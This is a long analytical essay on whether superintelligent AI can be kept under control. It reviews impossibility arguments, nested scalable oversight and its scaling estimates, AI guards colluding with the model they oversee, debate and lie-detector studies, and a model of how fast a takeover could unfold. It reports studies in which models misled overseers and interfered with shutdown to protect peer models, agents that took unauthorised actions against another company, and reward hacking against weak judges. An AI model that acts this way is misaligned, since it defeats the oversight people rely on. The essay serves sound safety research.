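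*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of mathematical proof, to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But an AI can behave unpredictably and still stay within limits that people set.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case is mostly analogy. He cites established theorems from other fields, but applying each one to AI takes a further argument, and he generally gives a quotation instead. For example, Conant and Ashby proved in control theory that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But a safeguard doesn't have to be the best possible regulator, and a lock can keep out a burglar without a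 model of the burglar's mind. He also cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can combine people's preferences in a way that meets several reasonable conditions. That matters for choosing an AI's goals, but not for whether the AI could escape.

Yampolskiy recognises that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof works "only for arbitrary programs", and that developers could in theory design an AI to be checkable, but he doubts that they will. He estimates from conference attendance that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers, he reasons, there would be only about a 9% chance that the first AI of general human ability came from people who had designed it for safety, leaving a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

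The worry about priorities is reasonable, but the calculation doesn't support the conclusion. Attendance at safety workshops is a poor guide to how a company will build its most advanced system. An AI whose designers neglected safety is still a particular program with a known design, running on computers its developers own, so it is not arbitrary in the sense the theorem requires.

These arguments rest on a simpler claim, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Yampolskiy argues that the controlling mechanism would have to be at least as intelligent as the AI, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could control a superintelligence. He compares humanity's best prospects to those of a baby, whose parents look after it but aren't under its control. The claim may well be right, but he doesn't prove it. It depends on whether an overseer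 can make up for being less intelligent by having more information, more resources and the power to switch the AI off.

### Is imperfect control hopeless?

Much of this literature requires control to be perfect. Sawsan Haider, in a paper on AI containment, defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. By that standard, people don't completely control aircraft, power stations or their employees either.

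Yampolskiy thinks that AI is different because the stakes are existential, and that in such cases "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he concludes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which he calls "a lot better than doing nothing". These two statements are hard to reconcile. Safety can be partial even when the risk is extinction, because a 1% chance of extinction is far better than a 50% chance.

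A better argument for his position is that small risks add up. If control has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63%. If the annual risk is 0.01%, the chance over a century is about 1%. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period, which is a good reason not to rely on imperfect control forever.

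The annual risk need not stay constant, though. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Imperfect control could also be good enough for the limited period in which Redwood Research plans to rely on it, if that period is short and the annual risk is low.

To prove that control is hopeless, someone would have to show that above some level of capability, every practical set of safeguards would probably fail. The proof would need a measure of capability, a description of what the AI has access to, and a lower bound on the chance of failure. None of these theorems includes all three. How often safeguards fail is largely an experimental question, and researchers have begun to measure it for some kinds of oversight.

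Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved that superintelligence can be controlled either, and he puts the burden of proof on those who claim it can. That seems fair for a company about to switch one on. But it would be unreasonable to demand a mathematical proof of safety. People don't have one for their phones, which they trust because billions of programs have run without disaster. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this kind of confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and they have a point, since nobody has experience with one and, unlike a phone, it might try to get around its safeguards.

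## Can weaker AIs be used to oversee stronger ones?

Weaker AIs can oversee stronger ones at some tasks, but researchers have tested this only in simple settings and across modest differences in ability. Carlsmith argues that people would probably need better-than-human help to block a superintelligence's superhuman strategies. Other AIs are the obvious source of that help. Whether they could provide it depends on how capable they would have to be and whether they would side with the AI they were guarding.

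He has also discussed a more pessimistic hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from being able to take over. (An agent here is an AI that makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of goals.) If this is true, control is fragile. Suppose a company uses five superintelligences to guard a sixth. The sixth can't take over while the other five oppose it, but all six might succeed together, and adding a seventh would only make the potential alliance stronger. The company would be safe only as long as the guards didn't want to join in, so it would have to know what they wanted, and control is meant to work without that knowledge.

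He finds the hypothesis plausible enough to worry about, but not obviously true, and he doesn't rule out keeping several superintelligences from coordinating. Carlsmith points out that a developer might also get superhuman help without a superintelligent agent, by using many less capable AIs, AIs that excel in a single field, or AIs that are less inclined to pursue goals, perhaps with people involved. For example, a chess program can spot a world champion's mistakes, and nobody worries that it will conspire with the champion.

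The guards would also have advantages that don't depend on intelligence. There could be a great many of them, they could spend a long time examining each plan, and they would know and control the AI's surroundings. The AI couldn't practise its escape, because it might not get another chance after a failed attempt.

### Trusted and untrusted guards

Control researchers call an AI trusted if its developers can assume that it isn't scheming, and untrusted if they can't. People count as trusted, and so do AIs that are too weak to scheme. Carlsmith's example is GPT-4, a model from 2023. A second copy of the AI being overseen is untrusted. An untrusted AI may still be loyal, and being trusted doesn't make an AI good at oversight. The AIs most able to recognise a superintelligence's plans are likely to be the hardest to trust.

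Untrusted overseers are a problem mainly because they might all fail together. Suppose three overseers check a plan, and each has a 90% chance of recognising it as harmful. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 20% chance that all three are schemers who would deliberately let the plan through, the chance of missing it rises to just over 20%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 20%.

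Developers could try to stop the guards from colluding with the superintelligence. They might, for example, plant harmful outputs among the real ones and check that the guards report them. A guard that can't tell planted outputs from real ones risks being caught whenever it stays silent. With enough measures like this, a superintelligence would have to coordinate with its guards without communicating, succeed on the first try, and use a scheme that other AIs had looked for and missed.

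Carlsmith thinks this could make a takeover harder, and that it is more promising when the AIs involved are fairly weak. But he calls it "an extremely dicey game" with a superintelligence, because if it has plans that people can't foresee or recognise, it may also have ways of colluding that they can't. People would need superhuman help to prevent those too. He would therefore not rely on untrusted AIs for substantial help in overseeing a superintelligence. He is more hopeful about trusted AIs, if people can find a way to get superhuman oversight from them.

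There is already some evidence that AIs protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave models office tasks, such as grading another model's work, in which doing the job honestly would get the other model shut down. All eight models they tested sometimes protected the other model, such as by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown, and the rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. The prompts never mentioned protecting the other model. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned of their relationship with the other model from documents they read during the task.

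*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. For one model, the rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the other AI with a human employee who faced dismissal, the four models tested protected the person about as often as they had protected the AI. Within one family of models, the behaviour became less common as the models got larger, though not steadily.

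This makes a special loyalty among AIs look less likely, but an overseer that lets a colleague off out of something like sympathy has still failed. The replication also cites a real incident in which OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up a message board without permission and had taken unauthorised actions to help one another.

If untrusted help is this risky, the main alternative is to build up trusted help in stages. People and weak trusted AIs would oversee a slightly stronger AI closely enough to make it trustworthy, that AI would help oversee the next one, and so on. At every stage, the overseers would be only a little less capable than the AI they were checking, so their numbers and extra time might make up the difference. Methods for supervising stronger AIs with weaker overseers are called scalable oversight, and the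 staged version is called nested scalable oversight. It is still mostly a proposal. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that using AIs to supervise other AIs leads to a regress, since each overseer needs its own overseer. A chain that starts with people has an end, but its success isn't guaranteed. A few researchers have tried to estimate the probability that it works.

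### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an adversary, called Houdini, that tries to get away with something and an overseer, called the Guard, that tries to stop it. They had language models of different abilities play both roles against one another and recorded which model won.

They then gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as an adversary and one as an overseer. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, then

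P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues wanted to know how these ratings depend on general ability. As a rough measure of that, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model is so bad at the game that small improvements make no difference, just as a toddler loses every game of chess. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and further intelligence adds nothing. Two superintelligences playing noughts and crosses would always draw. In symbols, if g is a model's general rating, its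 rating in a particular game is

- E₁, if g is below a lower limit g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and an upper limit g₂;
- E₂, if g is above g₂.

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. In a test of this idea, models wrote programs to play a simple counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results broadly followed the expected shape, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

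Whether a large capability gap makes oversight fail depends on the task, and in particular on whether each side's performance plateaus as its capability grows. If the adversary's performance levels off, an AI far beyond human ability would be no harder to oversee at that task than a moderately clever one. If the adversary keeps improving while the overseer's performance levels off, oversight will eventually fail.

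### Four games

The main experiments used four games, which gave quite different results. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight with the best number of stages succeeds when the target AI is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters stayed about level | 51.7% |
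| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a party game | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the adversary has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improved, adversaries stayed about level | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, whereas a side that played at random in the other games would almost never win. More encouragingly, cleverer judges did better in Debate, while cleverer debaters did not become harder to judge. Engels and colleagues found much the same on three of the four sets of questions they used. On the fourth, results changed little with cleverer judges or cleverer debaters.

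The code game has the most worrying trend, because greater ability helped the adversary more than the overseer. But the adversaries started from a weak position, and even the strongest did little better than 50% against the weakest overseers. More capable adversaries did better because they were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked. They were no better at getting a working flaw past the overseer, so their gains came from programming skill rather than any noticeable improvement in deception.

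### Overseeing in stages

Engels and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how well nested oversight would work. Their calculation divides the gap between the first overseer and the target AI into equal steps. The first overseer faces an AI one step above it. If the oversight succeeds, that AI becomes the next overseer and faces an AI one step higher. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

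The calculation is simplest when a point of general ability is worth one point in both roles, which means that both slopes are 1. Three numbers then determine the result:

- G, the general gap, is how far the target AI exceeds the first overseer in general ability.
- D, the task gap, is how far the target's rating as an adversary exceeds the first overseer's rating as an overseer.
- n is the number of steps.

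The chance of success is

P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^n

Each step covers a general gap of G/n. The overseer's head start, G − D, is its lead over an adversary with the same general ability. In the first example, an even game, the two are evenly matched at equal ability. G and D are both 400, so the head start is 0. In the second, a favourable game, G is 800 and D is 0, so the head start is 800.

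| Steps | Even game (G = 400, D = 400) | Favourable game (G = 800, D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 83% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 85% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in the even game. However small the steps are, the overseer is still a little weaker than the AI it faces, so it has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at each one, and more steps mean more chances to fail.

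In the favourable game, a single step uses up the overseer's whole head start and leaves an even contest. With two steps, the overseer keeps a lead of 400 points at each step and wins each about 91% of the time, so it succeeds 83% of the time overall. Success peaks at five steps and then falls slowly, because each extra step adds more risk than it removes from the others. When a game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or one for every 174 points of general gap.

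The same formula can be used to estimate how large a capability gap nested oversight could bridge. The overseer's head start can be expressed as its chance of beating an adversary of equal general ability. The table below gives the highest chance of overall success achievable using any number of steps.

| Overseer's chance against an equal | General gap of 400 | General gap of 800 | General gap of 1,600 |
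|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no head start) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 91% (head start of 400) | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 99% (head start of 800) | 94% | 88% | 78% |

If the overseer wins 91% of the time against an equal, nested oversight drops to a 50% chance of success at a gap in general capability of about 500 points. If it wins 99% of the time, the gap is about 4,500 points, so a fairly small improvement in the odds at each stage lets the chain reach much further. On this model, the capability gap at which oversight fails depends on the task, and developers could move it by choosing or designing tasks that favour the overseer.

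Overseers may not keep their head start, however. In the code game they start ahead, but adversaries gain more from each point of general ability and eventually overtake them. Two steps of oversight work best over a middle range of capability gaps. Beyond that range a single step is best, and its chance of success keeps falling as the gap grows. This is the closest the study comes to a threshold for control. In games like Mafia, where overseers gain faster than adversaries, their position improves further up the chain, so the early stages are the most dangerous.

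In a plain-language post about the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers say that success in their games falls to almost zero at a general gap of around 1,000 points. (In the paper, however, success in Debate levels off near the 50% that guessing would achieve.) They conclude that people hoping to control superintelligence should look for games that favour the overseer more.

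### The half-life of control

A chain of overseers that works once may have to work again for the next generation of AI. Engels and colleagues suppose that a developer relies on nested oversight at regular intervals of length τ, that each use has the same probability p of failing, and that any failure means a permanent loss of control. The control half-life is the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%:

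half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a company builds a new generation every year, and each attempt has the 12% risk of failure from the favourable game above. The half-life is then about 5.4 years. Building a new generation every two years would double the half-life, so slowing down gives people more time even if oversight doesn't improve. The formula assumes that p never changes, so it overstates the risk if people get better at oversight and understates it if AIs improve faster than oversight does.

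Engels and colleagues call p the Compton constant. According to an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating that its chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000. Nobody has a comparable estimate for superintelligence. The paper mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the risk negligible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put it at 10–20%. The American standard for nuclear reactors is a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, and the risk of oversight failing is far higher than that even in the favourable game.

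### How much can the percentages tell us?

The researchers tested single contests, not a chain of overseers. They fitted lines to the results and calculated how a chain would do if its stages were independent. Real stages might not be independent, because a weakness that one overseer misses in its successor could make the successor worse at noticing the same weakness in the next AI.

The estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, well short of 400, let alone 1,000. Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines would continue without levelling off. The estimates are too pessimistic if adversaries level off first, and too optimistic if overseers do. The general ratings are also imperfect, because people voting for the answer they prefer may reward style as well as intelligence.

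The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The adversaries were only following instructions to misbehave, and an AI that wanted to escape might behave differently. The games were also simple, and people could often spot the flaws in the code game easily. In Wargames, a third AI narrated the story and decided who had won, so the results partly reflect what that AI found plausible.

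The debate game is simple, but its more important limitation for this question is that it assumes the two debaters really oppose each other. Capable AIs might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues acknowledge but leave aside. This is the same problem as colluding guards, since a weak judge relies on one strong AI to expose the other.

Nested oversight also depends on turning successful oversight into successful alignment at every stage, which none of the games measures. An overseer that catches an AI's misbehaviour has controlled it for the moment, but that AI can become a trusted overseer only if it isn't scheming. A high win rate doesn't show this, because a schemer could pass the test and then be put in charge of overseeing the next AI.

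These are good reasons not to apply the four percentages to any future AI. The point about head starts is more robust because it doesn't depend on the particular models or games. It requires only that small gaps are easier to oversee than large ones and that the stages don't fail together.

### When does a weak judge benefit from a strong AI?

Experiments from 2026 have used stronger models to study more closely what a weak judge needs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper compared this with a version in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

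The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In one of these, the strong model solved 62.5% of the logic problems alone and the judge solved only 12.5%, yet adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of argument after a single independent critique made no measurable difference.

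In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked the solution less often when they had a critic, and tended to treat its opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. But the results suggest that a large gap in ability can even be useful, provided some of the stronger AI's ability is used to help the judge and the judge still does its own checking.

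Whether the judge is a person may also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. They designed the experiment so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer did not help.

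AI judges gained much less. With no initial belief provided, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that may have been chance. In most other settings, AI judges showed no gain comparable to people's. Groups of people reached 65.3% with weighted voting, while panels of AI judges did not significantly improve on their starting accuracy, even with more members. This is a concern for nested oversight, where AIs would do most of the judging. The results for people are only mildly encouraging, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would get on a question with two possible answers.

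A judge faces a harder test when developers use its verdicts to train an AI, because the AI gets many chances to learn which mistakes the judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. ("RLAIF" means training an AI on feedback from another AI, and "reward hacking" means earning good marks without doing the task properly.) When a weaker judge saw only the AI's solutions, the AI soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic also took part, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The AI's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the AI on the correct answers.

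An even weaker judge failed sooner, but another round of debate could make up for that. This supports the idea that better methods can partly compensate for a wider capability gap. But in early runs, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every case until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that AIs trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take measures like this.

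Overseers can also gain an advantage by examining the AI's internal activity. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors that read this activity and flag suspicious answers while developers prepare the model's training data. The method worked better on larger models. With the detectors set to flag 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in a small model and 14% in one about 400 times larger. Larger models seem to represent truth and falsehood more distinctly, which makes the difference easier to detect.

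So greater capability can make an AI easier to oversee in at least one respect, but only if the detector is trained on the right examples. Detectors trained on one kind of deception and used on another wrongly flagged up to 14% of honest answers in one family of models and more than 40% in another, compared with under 2% for detectors trained on the right kind. The lies were also obvious from the conversation, so an overseer could have caught them without looking inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues still need to test the method on lies that a reader couldn't spot, which would matter most with a superintelligence.

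## How far does intelligence go without knowledge and access?

Intelligence probably goes furthest where an AI can test its ideas quickly, as it can with software. It goes less far where the AI has to wait for laboratory experiments, or needs power stations and factories that people run. Some researchers conclude that the focus should be on what an AI knows and what its developers let it do, because these affect the risk more than its capability does.

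Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, develops this view in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He argues that intelligence alone can't remove most of the obstacles to a superintelligent AI causing a catastrophe within days or weeks, though he doesn't deny that superintelligence is possible.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

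Luuk defines intelligence narrowly, as skill in choosing which ideas to test. If two AIs have the same information and computing budget, the more intelligent one makes proposals that pass the test more often. Knowledge is the relevant information an AI can get without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions open to the AI, given its permissions, tools and physical surroundings. Control researchers use the word in almost the opposite sense. An AI with a lot of control in Luuk's sense is one that its developers barely control, so "access" is a less confusing name.

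He gives each of the three a score between 0 and 1 and writes

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term is what an AI achieves by making discoveries and acting on them. The second is what it achieves by following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third is the effect of access alone, as when an autocrat of ordinary ability does enormous harm through the army and ministries. Every term contains C, so an AI with no access has no effect on the world, however intelligent or knowledgeable it is.

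Luuk uses Archimedes to show why knowledge matters. Archimedes was one of the most brilliant people in history, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experimental results that prompted the theory.

The examples are persuasive, but the formula can't show that access matters more than intelligence, because it assumes this. It simplifies to C(1 + K + IK). Even with perfect knowledge, raising I from 0 to 1 only raises competence from 2C to 3C, so a superintelligence would be just 50% more competent than something with no intelligence. Luuk says the formula is an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula also treats the three scores as separate inputs, although an intelligent AI might be able to gain access it didn't start with.

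### What would a fast catastrophe require?

Luuk breaks the story of a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions:

- T1: Someone creates a superintelligent AI.
- T2: The AI already has the knowledge it needs.
- T3: If it doesn't, it can get the missing knowledge quickly.
- T4: It can quickly turn this knowledge into enough access to cause a catastrophe.
- T5: Enough knowledge and enough access together make it competent to cause one.
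- T6: It promptly uses that competence to do harm.

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4, T5 and T6 are all true and either T2 or T3 is true. T5 is close to a definition, and T6 is the alignment problem, which Luuk sets aside by assuming the worst. That leaves knowledge and access, where he doubts T3 because physical experiments are slow and T4 because institutions can require independent approval for dangerous actions.

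Multiplying the six probabilities together would not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. The conditions aren't independent, since a more intelligent AI is more likely to satisfy both T3 and T4. Disaster could also come by accident or more slowly, without meeting these conditions, as Luuk acknowledges.

Luuk calls a step slow if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that Bostrom would call a transition to superintelligence over months or years "moderate" and reserves "slow" for decades or centuries. So even if Luuk is right, a catastrophe could develop faster than governments usually act.

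### How much faster could a superintelligence make discoveries?

To estimate what intelligence adds, Luuk imagines an agent with a pool of ideas to test, of which a share *r* are productive. With probability *b*, the agent picks the best idea in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random and has a chance *r* of choosing a productive one. The number *b* represents its intelligence. The chance that its next test is productive is therefore

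b + (1 − b)r

The average number of tests per success is 1 divided by this chance. If every test takes the same time, the speed advantage of an agent with intelligence b₁ over one with intelligence b₂ is

(b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

Luuk uses 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one.

| Share of ideas that are productive (r) | Superintelligent agent's chance per test | Ordinary agent's chance per test | Speed advantage |
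|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 90% | 10% | 9 |

When most ideas work, intelligence hardly helps, because a random guess is usually good enough. As productive ideas become rarer, random guesses contribute less. The advantage of intelligence then approaches 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, and never exceeds that however hard the problem is.

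Luuk then ran simulations in which agents searched among 100 possible discoveries. The value of each discovery depended on which others the agent had made, and agents could test some ideas only after confirming others. He ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five intelligence levels. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten of the most important steps also needed authorisation. This made each of those steps take as long as 20 ordinary tests in the digital case and five in the physical case.

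| Scenario | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
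| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover. In the first scenario the problem is easy, so a superintelligence has little advantage. In the second its advantage is much larger, but only because the ordinary agent wastes time on useless ideas, and the superintelligence takes about as long as it did in the first. But even with a small advantage, an AI could cause a fast catastrophe if it finished before people could respond, and 13 tests might take very little time if they are digital.

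The same goes for authorisations. Luuk stresses that they slow the superintelligent agent the most, by a factor of 4.9 in the digital case compared with 1.6 for the ordinary agent. He explains that the superintelligent agent puts off the slow steps and then has to do them all at the end. But much of the effect is arithmetic. The authorisations add 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's, and adding similar delays to a short time and a long one brings their ratio closer to 1.

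Overseers need the delay itself, and if a digital test takes a second, 41 units is less than a minute. Real authorisations could take hours and a person can refuse them, whereas the simulated ones are always granted eventually. In these respects the simulations may understate how much authorisations help. But a real AI might find a way around an authorisation, which the simulated agents cannot do.

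The simulations don't clearly support Luuk's preference for restricting access over limiting intelligence. In the digital scenario, adding authorisations raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5, while replacing it with an ordinary agent raises the time to 90.3. The comparison depends on how long he makes the authorisations, but it gives no reason to think that limiting intelligence would be the weaker measure. Luuk replies that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improves itself, but this objection doesn't apply to never building the system.

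### How much comes from the assumptions?

Most of Luuk's conclusion about intelligence follows from how he set up the model. An agent's intelligence, *b*, can't go above 1, at which point it picks the best available idea every time. He reports that raising *b* from 0.9 to 1 makes agents only 1.02 to 1.12 times faster, and infers that more sophisticated thinking would add little. But an agent that is already right nine times out of ten can become only about 1.11 times faster by being right every time.

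The ceiling of 9 depends just as heavily on giving the ordinary agent a *b* of 0.1. Luuk also tried 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the ceiling to 100 and 1,000. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent was 54.5 and 77.2 times faster than these weaker agents. Nobody has measured *b* for human scientists. If a perfect agent needs one test per discovery, we can say in general only that its advantage equals the average number of tests the other agent needs, which might be ten for one problem and ten thousand for another.

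Speed is also a poor measure of intelligence when mistakes have serious consequences. A failed test in the model only wastes time, but an AI trying to get past its overseers may not get a second attempt. Suppose that five steps must all work the first time and that guessing never helps. An agent with *b* at 0.9 would succeed 59% of the time, and one with *b* at 0.1 would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The first agent would be about 59,000 times as likely to succeed, though only 9 times as fast in the model. With 50 steps, raising *b* from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the chance of success from 0.5% to 61%, although by Luuk's measure it would make the agent only 10% faster.

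*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Oxford University researcher Toby Ord, describes the same problem with measuring AI progress. A system's average time between failures can grow without limit while its success rate only approaches 100%. Ord points out that even if people agreed on how to rank AIs by intelligence, it would be unclear how to assign numbers to them. A maximum score of 1 might look like a natural limit on one scale, even though systems that score close to it differ enormously on another.

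Luuk's model assumes that each test takes a fixed time, which he calls its strongest structural commitment. A superintelligence might get around this limit by inventing better instruments, finding cheaper substitutes for an experiment or testing several ideas at once. Luuk replies that people would first have to validate these methods at the usual speed, but he accepts that later tests could then be much faster, which his simulations leave out.

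Learning to run tests faster could make a large difference. In the physical scenario, a perfect agent needs about nine tests of 100 time units each, or 902 units in total. If the agent also learned from each test how to make the next one 10% shorter, nine tests would take about 613 units. If it learned to halve the time of each successive test, they would take about 200, and even an unlimited number of further tests would add less than one unit.

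Ord doubts that times could keep shrinking like this. He shows that when AIs help to build better AIs, their progress can't become infinitely fast unless the time each loop of improvement takes falls towards zero. Some loops take seconds, such as improving the software around a model, while others take months or decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Ord expects AI to shorten many of them substantially before each reaches a minimum. If he is right, physical experiments would slow an AI down, but perhaps much less than we would expect from the pace of today's laboratories.

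Each test in the model also gives only a yes or no about one idea. Luuk says that more informative experiments would make little difference because the best agent already wastes almost no tests. But that agent still needs one test for each discovery, and an experiment that confirmed several ideas at once would lower that minimum.

Finally, Luuk counts something as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it, so reasoning alone can't produce knowledge about the physical world. He gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. This may be a good rule for science, but an AI could act on an unconfirmed belief. NASA put two astronauts on the space shuttle's first flight into orbit, in 1981, because calculations and years of tests on the parts had made engineers confident enough. The example supports Luuk to some extent, since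 those tests were slow. But it also suggests that an AI may not need a separate experiment for each idea it wants to use, and that people may already have done many of the experiments it does need.

### When an AI can learn quickly

Luuk accepts that his argument about slow experiments is weakest in digital domains, where a test can take a fraction of a second and an AI can run many at once. This exception is large because money, communications and much of the world's infrastructure depend on computers, and AIs became much better at attacking computer networks during 2026. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval before a computer can do anything critical. Such restrictions can't stop an AI whose actions take effect as soon as it gains access, as they could with automated financial transfers that nobody has to approve.

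Automated laboratories might weaken the argument in physical domains too. Luuk replies that running more experiments in parallel doesn't make any one of them finish sooner, and that some can't begin until others have ended. In his example of drug development, making a new compound takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Large laboratories would also need people's permission and money, so an AI would still depend on access. The drug example probably exaggerates the delay for an AI that means harm, because much of the time goes into protecting patients.

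It is also possible that people already know enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe, but that nobody has been clever enough to combine that knowledge. Then T2 would be true, and it would not matter that experiments are slow. Luuk's remaining defence would be to restrict the AI's access.

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, think intelligence could make up for a lot of missing information. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might work out a lot from very little evidence, so withholding information would not be a reliable safeguard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that once AIs could improve themselves well enough, they would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". The wiki article *AI Takeoff* gives two of his reasons for expecting a sudden change: there may be large stocks of unused resources for an AI to exploit, and small changes to a mind can have large effects, as the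 small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees seems to show.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that a modest change in brains can eventually transform what a species can do, but weaker evidence about how quickly. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they built a steam engine, and they spent much of that time accumulating the kind of knowledge that Archimedes lacked. An AI would start with most of that knowledge already written down. That would remove much of the delay, but the AI would still need the results of experiments that nobody has done.

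Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives a more recent version of the pessimistic case. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that works more like a human brain. He expects it to arrive within two years of when that approach starts to look important, perhaps much sooner. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't put much weight on AIs improving themselves.

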